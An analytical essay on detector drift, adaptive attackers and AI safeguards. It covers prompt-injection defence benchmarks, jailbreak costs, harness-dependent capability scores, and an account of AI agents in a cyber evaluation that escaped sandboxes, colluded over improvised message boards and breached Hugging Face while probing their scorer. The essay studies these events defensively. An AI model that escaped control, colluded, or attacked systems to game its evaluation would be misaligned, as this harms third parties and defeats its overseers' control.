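These counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were false. The pandemic may have filled the wards with patients unlike those in the model's training data. It may have raised the true share of patients with sepsis, in which case many of the alerts were correct. Or fever and fast breathing, which used to suggest sepsis, may have become signs of a virus instead. Each explanation matches one of the kinds of drift described earlier, and telling them apart would require confirmed diagnoses. Whatever the cause, nurses and doctors had 410 more alerts a day to deal with.

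Slower change can do damage that is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model raised seven more false alarms than it had in its original period and missed one more case, which a doctor on the ward would hardly notice.

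### What new data without labels cannot reveal

New inputs are usually plentiful, and correct labels for them are scarce. A developer would therefore like to know how well a detector is doing from the inputs alone. A result in learning theory, the domain-adaptation bound, shows how far this can go. Call the old conditions the source and the new ones the target. For any detector h:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + distance between source and target + λ

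Any two detectors of the type under consideration disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The distance is the largest gap between these two rates over all possible pairs of detectors. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on source and target that any detector of this type can achieve, and h\* is the detector that achieves it.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on a target input only if h\* is wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source inputs plus the distance. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus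 the distance plus λ, the sum of the source and target errors of h\*.

A developer can measure the source error with old labelled data and estimate the distance by comparing old and new inputs. But λ includes the error of h\* under the new conditions, which nobody can calculate without correct labels from those conditions. Suppose a detector's source error is 2 percent and the inputs have not changed, so the distance is zero. If the correct labels have not changed either, the detector is still wrong 2 percent of the time. If instead the correct label has flipped for 30 percent of the inputs, any detector must get each of those inputs wrong either before or after the flip, so λ is at least 30 percent, and the old detector's error is now at least 28 percent. The developer cannot tell these two cases apart from unlabelled data, which are identical in both.

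The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't prove that a detector has got worse. In LAMDA, which used a different measure of distance, the features of apps generally moved further from those of the training years over time, yet the detectors did better in 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. A monitor that tracks only the inputs can therefore flag harmless changes and miss changes in what the inputs mean. The sepsis study illustrates the limited value of unlabelled data. A model given 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017 to 2019 missed about as many cases as one retrained only on labelled patients up to 2016.

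Labels are even harder to get for the AI assistant. The developer can see that someone asked for a script, but whether the script harmed anyone depends on what happened later on someone else's computer.

### The price of retraining

The obvious remedy is to label new data and retrain the detector. Kan and colleagues simulated doing this monthly over four years. When they didn't label every app, they labelled those whose scores were closest to the boundary between malicious and harmless, because those labels should improve the detector most. The working days in this table are based on an estimate they cite that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand.

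| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over four years | Working days at 80 a day | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 25 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 126 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 252 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| All | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.794 | 0.819 |

The first 25 days of labeling bring almost half of the total gain. Going from a quarter of the apps to all of them takes another 1,890 days and adds about 0.03. A small, steady budget for labels is therefore worth having. The totals would be much larger in practice, though, because the study used only about 1 percent of the apps in its source archive.

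These results make retraining look better than it would in practice, because the labels came from antivirus verdicts that had had years to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts take about a year to become stable, so a company that retrains every month has to use provisional labels or wait. Of the 21,359 apps from 2017 that Haque and colleagues counted as malicious, 1,108 were later judged harmless, although the apps themselves had not changed.

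Retraining can also erase what a detector has learned. Haque and colleagues updated one detector each year using only the newest apps, and retrained another each year on all the apps collected to date. After the 2025 update, the average F1 across all years was 0.73 for the first method and 0.89 for the second. The last update, which had only 23 malicious apps, probably caused much of the loss. Keeping a small store of 200 old examples for each update raised the first method's score to 0.81.

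Other remedies don't need new labels, at least at first. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a model that marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. Kan and colleagues tried a similar approach with apps. It raised DeepDrebin's AUT from 0.49 to 0.61 but set aside 35,127 apps for manual checking, which would take 439 days at 80 apps a day. Drebin's AUT rose by only 0.04. Withholding a prediction makes sense where a doctor is already at the bedside, but a company that screens apps still has to pay someone to check them.

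A method for handling drift can itself go out of date. CADE, which finds apps unlike those in the training data and helps a malware detector adapt to them, had an F1 score of 0.89 on the API Graph dataset but 0.44 on the LAMDA dataset, where it missed 47 percent of the malware.

### Drift that somebody causes

Much of what malware researchers call concept drift is a response to a system's defences, and so isn't drift in the strict sense. Angioni and colleagues attribute the changes in Android apps both to attackers who adjust their malware to avoid detection and to honest programmers who adopt new tools. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in computer networks as permanent and partly adversarial, and notes that it affects ordinary traffic as well as attacks.

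The data rarely show which cause produced the drift, because a collection of apps records the date and verdict for each app but not why its author wrote it that way. SoumniBot, a malicious Android program that Haque and colleagues mention, is plainly a case of evasion, since it scrambles the file in which an app declares its components so that analysis tools can't read it properly. But when common web addresses start appearing in malware, its authors may be imitating honest apps or just using the same advertising services as everyone else.

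How much retraining helps depends on what caused the drift. If a new version of Android made the detector worse, retraining should help until the next version arrives. If attackers made it worse, they can examine the retrained detector and start adapting their malware again, perhaps within days. Labelling the apps nearest the detector's decision boundary also works less well against attackers, because malware that looks clearly harmless to the detector is far from the boundary, so nobody will check it.

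For the same reason, tests on old apps probably understate the danger. The people who wrote malware between 2015 and 2018 were mostly trying to evade the antivirus products of the time, and probably few of them had reason to study Drebin. Attackers would have reason to study a widely used detector, and only a test that lets them respond to it would measure the effect.

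## Adversaries who adapt to the defence

An adaptive adversary limits how much a developer can learn from past attacks. People chose those attacks to beat the old defence and will choose different ones to beat the new one, so last month's inputs are a biased sample of next month's, rather than the slightly outdated sample they would be under drift.

Suppose the AI assistant's developer has a record of 1,000 requests for ransomware, 950 in plain words and 50 in disguise. A new filter that stops every plain request and misses every disguised one would have stopped 95 percent of them. After it goes live, half of the people it stops give up and the other half learn to disguise their requests. The developer now receives 525 requests, all disguised, and the filter stops none of them. The 95 percent rate was correct for the past requests but did not predict how the filter would perform once people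 adapted. The filter still reduced the number of successful requests from 1,000 to 525, a benefit that neither the 95 percent rate nor the later rate of zero measures.

### The order of play

Let L(d, a) be the loss when the defender chooses defence d and the attacker chooses attack a. An attacker who moves second sees d and picks the attack that does the most damage. A defender who expects this picks the defence with the smallest worst case:

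min over d of max over a of L(d, a)

A test on a fixed set of attacks measures the average of L(d, a) over attacks chosen beforehand. That average can't be higher than the loss from the worst attack in the set, and the attacker may know a worse one outside it. So although a fixed test can show that a defence is bad, it can't show that the worst case is tolerable.

Take two buildings that each hold goods worth 10, one guard, and a thief who can rob one building. The guard stops any robbery at the building where he is standing.

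| Guard's plan | Loss if the thief robs A | Loss if the thief robs B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always at B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tosses a coin every night | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 on average |

If the guard stands at A with probability p, the owner loses 10(1 − p) on average when the thief robs A and 10p when he robs B. The owner's worst-case average loss is smallest when these are equal, at p = 1/2. A thief who watches the guard for a month learns nothing useful except the odds. If the guard could move after the thief, he would go wherever the thief went and the owner would lose nothing.

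Randomising does not help if the thief can see where the guard is standing tonight, because he then robs the other building and the loss is 10 again. It also helps little if the thief can keep trying without penalty. Each attempt fails half the time, so if he makes five attempts, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 32 and the average loss rises to about 9.7. There is no reason to randomise when one defence, such as a fence that protects both buildings, is at least as good as the others against every attack.

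Attackers can often make repeated attempts to get past an AI safeguard. Varying a filter at random does little to stop them if they can resubmit a blocked request, but it helps more if the developer closes accounts after a few failed attempts.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an AI agent reads while it works. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user's request is legitimate, so an agent that refuses to do anything has also failed.

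*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared seven published defences under a fixed test and an adaptive test. Both tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office software, banking, travel and workplace chat, with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The fixed test used prewritten attack texts that never changed. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker watched what the defended agent did and revised its text. The researchers measured how often the attacker's task got done, and how often the user's task got done with and without an attack.

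On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the most effective attack against each defence rose from 21.7 percent in the fixed test to 41.8 percent in the adaptive test. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Defences with low failure rates in the fixed test had failure rates as high as 50 percent in the adaptive test.

The fixed test used 420 cases, but the adaptive test used only 40 because adaptive attacks are expensive to run. The researchers chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them, which could explain some of the increase. Readers can check this using the average over all attacks, rather than the single best one, because that average is also given for the undefended model. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B.

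| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeed, fixed test | Attacks that succeed, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text that came from outside | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around outside text | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | A separate classifier screens outside text | 10.3% | 27.9% |
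| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second, masked run | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | Further training of the model itself | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens outside text | 3.3% | 33.8% |

The undefended model did about equally badly in both tests, so harder cases alone are a poor explanation for the higher attack success rates further down. PIGuard had the best score on the fixed test and the worst on the adaptive one, where 33.8 percent of attacks succeeded. That is only four attacks out of 240 more than with no defence, so PIGuard probably made no difference there. Anyone who had chosen a defence by its fixed-test score would have chosen PIGuard. Sandwiching had a mediocre score on the fixed test, but it kept that score on the adaptive test and finished second. MetaSecAlign also did worse on the adaptive test, but it still cut successful attacks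 by more than half compared with no defence.

The result was unsurprising because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) and found that adaptive attackers could defeat ones that had looked strong in their developers' own evaluations.

He and colleagues also built their own defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, only 7 of 240 adaptive attacks (2.9 percent) succeeded against it. That is a good result, but the attackers were six general-purpose programs, and a person who had studied RETA might do better. The tests also covered only single sessions, although a real attacker could return to the same agent for weeks. Under adaptive attack, the agent finished the user's task less often with RETA than with MetaSecAlign, 55.8 percent of the time compared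 with 69.2 percent.

A fixed test is still useful if the researchers say what it covers. In *RAISED* (October 2026), Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues trained models to behave as if the injected text were absent. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model fell from 39.5 to 1.0 percent, and the model lost only one point on ordinary tasks. In their threat model, the adversary controls what one or more tools return to the agent, but not the user's request or the model's parameters. The threat model also limits the study to static attacks, which the adversary chooses independently of the defended model.

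Readers of that section will know that 1.0 percent does not predict the result against an attacker who studies RAISED. But the abstract omits this limit, and many people who choose software will read only the abstract. PIGuard and MetaSecAlign show that defences with scores this low against fixed attacks can have very different scores against adaptive ones.

### Attack types withheld from training

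A test that takes fewer resources than a full adaptive attack is to withhold whole types of attack from the defence's training, then test the defence on them. The data has to be split by type because, if the training and test sets contain reworded versions of the same attack, a defence can pass by recognising the wording, as malware detectors did on shuffled data.

He and colleagues ran this test on a model they had trained on the output of an automated attacker. The attacker had found a few formulas that worked and kept repeating them, so the training set had many examples but little variety. After training, the average success rate of the five withheld types of attack fell from 33.3 to 19.6 percent, though the rate for one type rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. The researchers conclude that the training failed to improve robustness to withheld attacks, which is harsher than their figures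 justify.

They then rewarded the automated attacker for finding new kinds of attack as well as for succeeding. Over five rounds of training, the success rate of another withheld type of attack fell from 50 to 20 percent. Without that reward, it rose from 20 to 25 percent. The two versions ended only 5 percentage points apart, and the one trained with the reward started out much more vulnerable, so this is weaker evidence that variety helps than the size of the fall suggests.

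Withheld attacks are still fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the defence. In a later comparison, a version of the defence without RETA's reasoning step let through 4.2 percent of withheld attacks but 17.5 percent of attacks from the strongest adaptive program. Passing a test on unfamiliar attack types is a reason to run an adaptive test next.

### Patching after the first attacks

A defender who cannot foresee every attack can still try to respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) starts from a few observed jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A language model writes many variants of each one, which the developer uses to update the defence. More variants generally helped. Using a more capable model to write them helped some defences but made hardly any difference to others.

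The gain from covering a whole family of attacks at once can be very large. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an October 2026 paper on games in which one side moves first, supposes that a defender discovers attacks by drawing one at random from N each round. When k attacks remain unrepaired, the average wait for the next new one is N/k rounds. With 100 attacks and a separate repair for each, the average time to repair them all is

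100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/1 ≈ 519 rounds

If the attacks instead fall into ten families of ten, and one repair closes a whole family, the sum is 10/10 + 10/9 + … + 10/1, or about 29 rounds. The calculation assumes that the list of attacks is finite, that every repair works, and that discoveries arrive at random. A real attacker would target the families that remain open, so the defender can't count on having 29 harmless rounds.

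Tensor Trust, an online game, provides evidence from human players, who write instructions for a language model that guards a pretend bank account and try to break into each other's accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 records from June 2023 to February 2024. Owners of breached accounts who returned within a week changed their defence in 78 percent of cases. Afterwards, attacks from the same family succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against those players, relative to other defenders. The changes were not assigned at random, and most accounts used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, so the exact figure may not carry over to current products.

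The game showed victims the full text of each attack so that they could repair their defences, but victims also used these texts against other players. Within a week, they reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03 percent of similar circulating attacks that had never reached them. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security reports could describe a technique without printing the complete attack, which would keep much of the benefit for repair.

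*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) reports a much bleaker result from tests in which AI agents attacked and repaired ordinary software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted a code change. In one round that the researchers reviewed, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found another way in. The rounds were part of continuing contests rather than independent trials, so 115 out of 117 is not a failure rate for patches in general.

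The two findings are compatible, because a patch can work well against a crowd of attackers and still fail against a persistent one who can read it. Chen and colleagues counted attacks of a known family from a crowd of players, most of whom had other accounts to rob. The software study examined whether one persistent attacker, who could read the patch, would find any way in. The developer of a hosted AI model has an advantage that the software's defender lacked, because users can't read the new filter and have to probe it from outside.

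Patching quickly slows attackers even if every patch eventually fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who patches every 24 hours. Someone planning an attack spends most of the day on other work and can use only a few answers before the jailbreak stops working. Suppose a project needs 200 answers, the attacker can use ten a day, and each new jailbreak takes seven hours to find. The attacker would need 140 hours to find 20 jailbreaks if the developer patches daily, but only 21 hours to find three if the developer patches weekly. This assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak at once, and any delay gives the attacker more answers.

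According to the safety case, the obvious test of such a system makes patching look useless, because paid testers who find a jailbreak can ask all their forbidden questions in an afternoon, before any patch arrives. In the test it proposes instead, the developer patches every 24 hours or after N successful requests, whichever comes first, where N is the largest number that a real attacker could use in a day.

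### What it costs to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system they had examined. The report also compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

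Those figures come from one of the best-defended subjects. Other subjects and other companies' systems were often much easier to attack. More capable models were not much safer, and capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

The Decoder reported that the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, in six hours, developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final version. The six hours here and the seven hours for biology don't establish a trend, because the subjects and systems differ.

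FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reports the cost of jailbreaking in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks against four models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one subject. The "guided" column gives the results when experts, rather than a random search, chose the combinations of techniques.

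| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks in 500 guided attempts | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of successful attempts on Grok 4.5 from 6 to 77 percent, so even the low dollar figures may overstate what a skilled attacker would pay. The $14,000 figure needs even more caution because Timm and colleagues left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target. It is a lower bound for an attacker who searches the way they did, and it does not measure what an adaptive adversary would pay.

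GPT-5.5 shows how much this exclusion could matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it either, although the Institute's experts had found one in six hours. Some of the difference may be due to OpenAI's updates between the two tests, and some to experts learning from each failed attempt.

### "Every defence has been broken"

At least for the systems that the Institute has tested, it is close to true that every defence can be broken. People sometimes infer from results like these that defence is futile, but that follows only if breaking the defence is also easy for everybody who would want to. The gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is evidence against that.

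An attacker who wants money will go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the cost. If a jailbreak costs $58, a fraudster who expects to make $2,000 will buy it. At $14,000 he won't, but a criminal group that expects $500,000 will, and a foreign intelligence service can easily afford it. Higher costs therefore deter casual, poor and unskilled attackers, who are probably the most numerous but not the most dangerous. For ordinary fraud, deterring them prevents much of the harm. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, one capable attacker is enough, so a developer can't justify the release by how many amateurs the cost deters.

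Finding a jailbreak also takes more work than using one. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and posts it on a forum, everyone else can use it without repeating that work. The 10-minute result shows what happens when a known weakness stays open. Patching published jailbreaks is worthwhile even if experts can always find more, because the next attacker has to search again. Developers can't patch jailbreaks this way once a model's weights are published.

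An attacker can also switch to a less protected model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, argues that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the least secure models available. If two models are equally useful for a crime, the attacker can choose the one that is cheaper to misuse, so $14,000 worth of protection on the other changes very little. A strong safeguard helps most when the protected model can do something that less protected models can't.

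That advantage is temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. The Institute responds to critics who call safeguards futile by arguing that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability and most attackers can't yet use it cheaply. For example, if it takes another year before criminals can cheaply find flaws in accounting software, the delay is valuable if the software's maker spends that year fixing them.

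## New abilities and threats left out of the model

A developer who watches only outside attackers will miss two other kinds of change. A model can become more capable when somebody gives it better tools, prompts or memory, even if its weights stay the same. The system itself can also become the source of harm, and a threat model that lists only people as actors would omit that threat.

### More ability from the same weights

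On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. The test is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports these as Astra's best scores with each harness.

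With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed for its own models. It kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long sessions, so Astra could reuse earlier work. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

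| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the harness's effect. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter scored 36 to 81 points higher than the Standard harness. Effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but barely affected them with the Provider Adapter. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay more for the extra ability.

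OpenAI had found the same effect five weeks earlier in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model did much better once OpenAI retained its reasoning and compressed its sessions. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with a score of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and so credited the new weights with a gain that came partly from better memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake.

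Neither score measures danger. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. They also last for many moves, which gives an unusually large advantage to a model that remembers its earlier reasoning. The same settings might add very little to a single answer about chemistry. The scores also measure what Astra can do, not what it will do without authorisation. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a sandbox, a closed environment where it could write and run its own code, and saw no evidence that it tried to break out.

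The scores show how much a safety decision can depend on the choice of harness. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of some dangerous skill, and the results look like the ones in the table. The model would score below the threshold at every effort setting with the Standard harness and above it at every setting with the Provider Adapter. The same is true of any threshold between 63 and 96 percent. An attacker will use whichever harness works better, so the developer should test with the best one it can find.

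OpenAI has recognised this problem since at least 2023, when its first policy for catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, noted that fine-tuning, tailored prompts and programs built around a model can bring out more of its abilities. OpenAI promised to test such enhanced versions against the worst case it knew of. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". That is correct, but a lower bound can't show that a model is below a danger threshold. The developer also needs a margin for later improvements, and the ARC scores suggest that the margin may have to be large.

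The revised framework calls for a new assessment when a significant new feature means the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. A change to two settings might not strike anyone as significant enough to require a new assessment. Outside programmers can also build a better harness without the developer's involvement.

Suppose a programmer publishes a free tool that stores the partial work of the AI assistant described earlier and feeds it back at the right moment. A ransomware project that took a novice three weeks might now take two days. The developer could find this out by repeating its pre-release tests with the tools users have built since release.

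### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published an account on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers events from May onwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved during the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

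The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from doing such work. It relied on sandboxes to isolate the agents from one another, its own systems and the internet. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

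This table compares what the evaluation took for granted with what happened.

| Assumption | What happened in July | Earlier event in OpenAI's own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent works separately | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another |
| Agents have no open access to the internet | Agents gained access from 8 July | Agents had gained access by 26 May |
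| An agent can solve its task in the intended way | Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible | On 8 May, an agent with an accidentally impossible task tried to break into an internal service |
| Agents attack only the program assigned to them | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | From 26 June, agents took control of an internal service |

Much of the trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI gave them the extra time to reveal their full cyber ability, but it also gave them more opportunity to look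 for ways around the test.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might produce information for the group. On 11 July most of the active agents turned to attacking Hugging Face. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway.

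Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for solutions online. But many of the agents had tasks with no genuine solution to steal, and they had already worked out how to produce the data that counted as proof of success. They assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had never added that check, so the agents could apparently have passed without attacking anyone.

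The scorer explanation fits these facts better, although some agents had looked for material about their tasks earlier in the week. A developer can protect the places that hold answers if agents only want answers, but if they want to know how they will be judged, any system that might contain a clue becomes a target, including other companies' systems.

The independent investigation had limits that affect how far its findings can be trusted. Its three researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers warn that this model made errors and may have described the attackers too charitably. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the agents had faked, though the ones the researchers found were obvious, small tests. The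 investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the main evidence on those is OpenAI's own account.

### How common such incidents are

Other companies' agents have gone out of bounds, as OpenAI's did. By mid-August 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies, and Meta had also reported an incident, according to reports that Infosecurity Magazine listed beside its article *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards.

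Like the engineering failures described earlier, these incidents can't give a failure rate, because they leave out the tests that went as planned.

A developer could reliably measure the failure rate per run and still badly underestimate the danger from agents that communicate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined the attack. Once agents can influence one another, a developer can't treat their failures as independent. The reactor failures at Fukushima Daiichi weren't independent either, because the same wave had reached all the reactors.

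### Whether anyone foresaw it

People call a threat unforeseen in at least three situations. Sometimes nobody responsible imagined the threat, so it was never written down. Sometimes they imagined it but discounted it, as with the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi. And sometimes the organisation accepted that it had to defend against the threat but did so poorly. Calling all three failures of imagination would lead a developer to hold more brainstorming sessions when it needed to fix an existing defence.

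OpenAI had considered the possibility of AI systems acting on their own. Its 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories of catastrophic risk and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on the list. The 2025 version split up autonomy and moved two parts, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, into a new group of research categories. The group also included "undermining safeguards". OpenAI would study these categories but, unlike the tracked categories, would not measure them for every major release.

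OpenAI's definitions of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards come close to describing what happened in 2026. It defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Undermining safeguards included deception and collusion with the models meant to supervise. To become a tracked category, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said its threat models for autonomy were not yet mature enough.

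Requiring that a danger be measurable excludes the dangers people understand least, where surprises are most likely. There is still a reasonable case for the requirement, because a company that tracks something it can't measure may produce a meaningless number and then trust it. Soon after the revision, the blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas. The objection looks stronger after the July 2026 incident, although the incident doesn't prove that a tracked category would have prevented it.

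The research label also makes OpenAI look more negligent than it was. Whenever a model reached a high level in any tracked category, the same framework required an additional report on safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intend. OpenAI took the tracked categories most seriously, and the entry for one of them, cybersecurity, warned that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

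However, the framework covered only "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that. A policy for catastrophes may do little to help an engineer decide whether odd network traffic justifies stopping a test.

OpenAI had anticipated some parts of the incident better than others. It had accepted that agents might try to leave a sandbox and had built controls against it, but the controls were too weak. It had also imagined a long cyberattack without human direction, but had given it a lower priority. OpenAI seems least likely to have imagined that a large group of agents, each with its own task, would form a common project and recruit others to it. The 2025 framework mentions collusion with supervising models but doesn't describe anything like this.

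By July, some OpenAI staff had already seen even that part. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led other staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the board's significance. A threat that staff have already seen in the logs can still surprise the people who can stop the work.

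### A new kind of threat or an ordinary security failure

OpenAI's report calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. It argues that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. The best evidence for this is the scale and speed of the attack. The agents shared discoveries and went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also found flaws that nobody had known about, which installing every available security update would not have closed.

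The threat was also unusual because it came from the agents themselves, not from an outside attacker or a disloyal employee. During training, agents sometimes earned rewards after using tools in ways that OpenAI had not intended, and its later review found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to improvised channels. A threat model that covers only people who might attack the system would miss an adversary that the developer's training had helped to produce.

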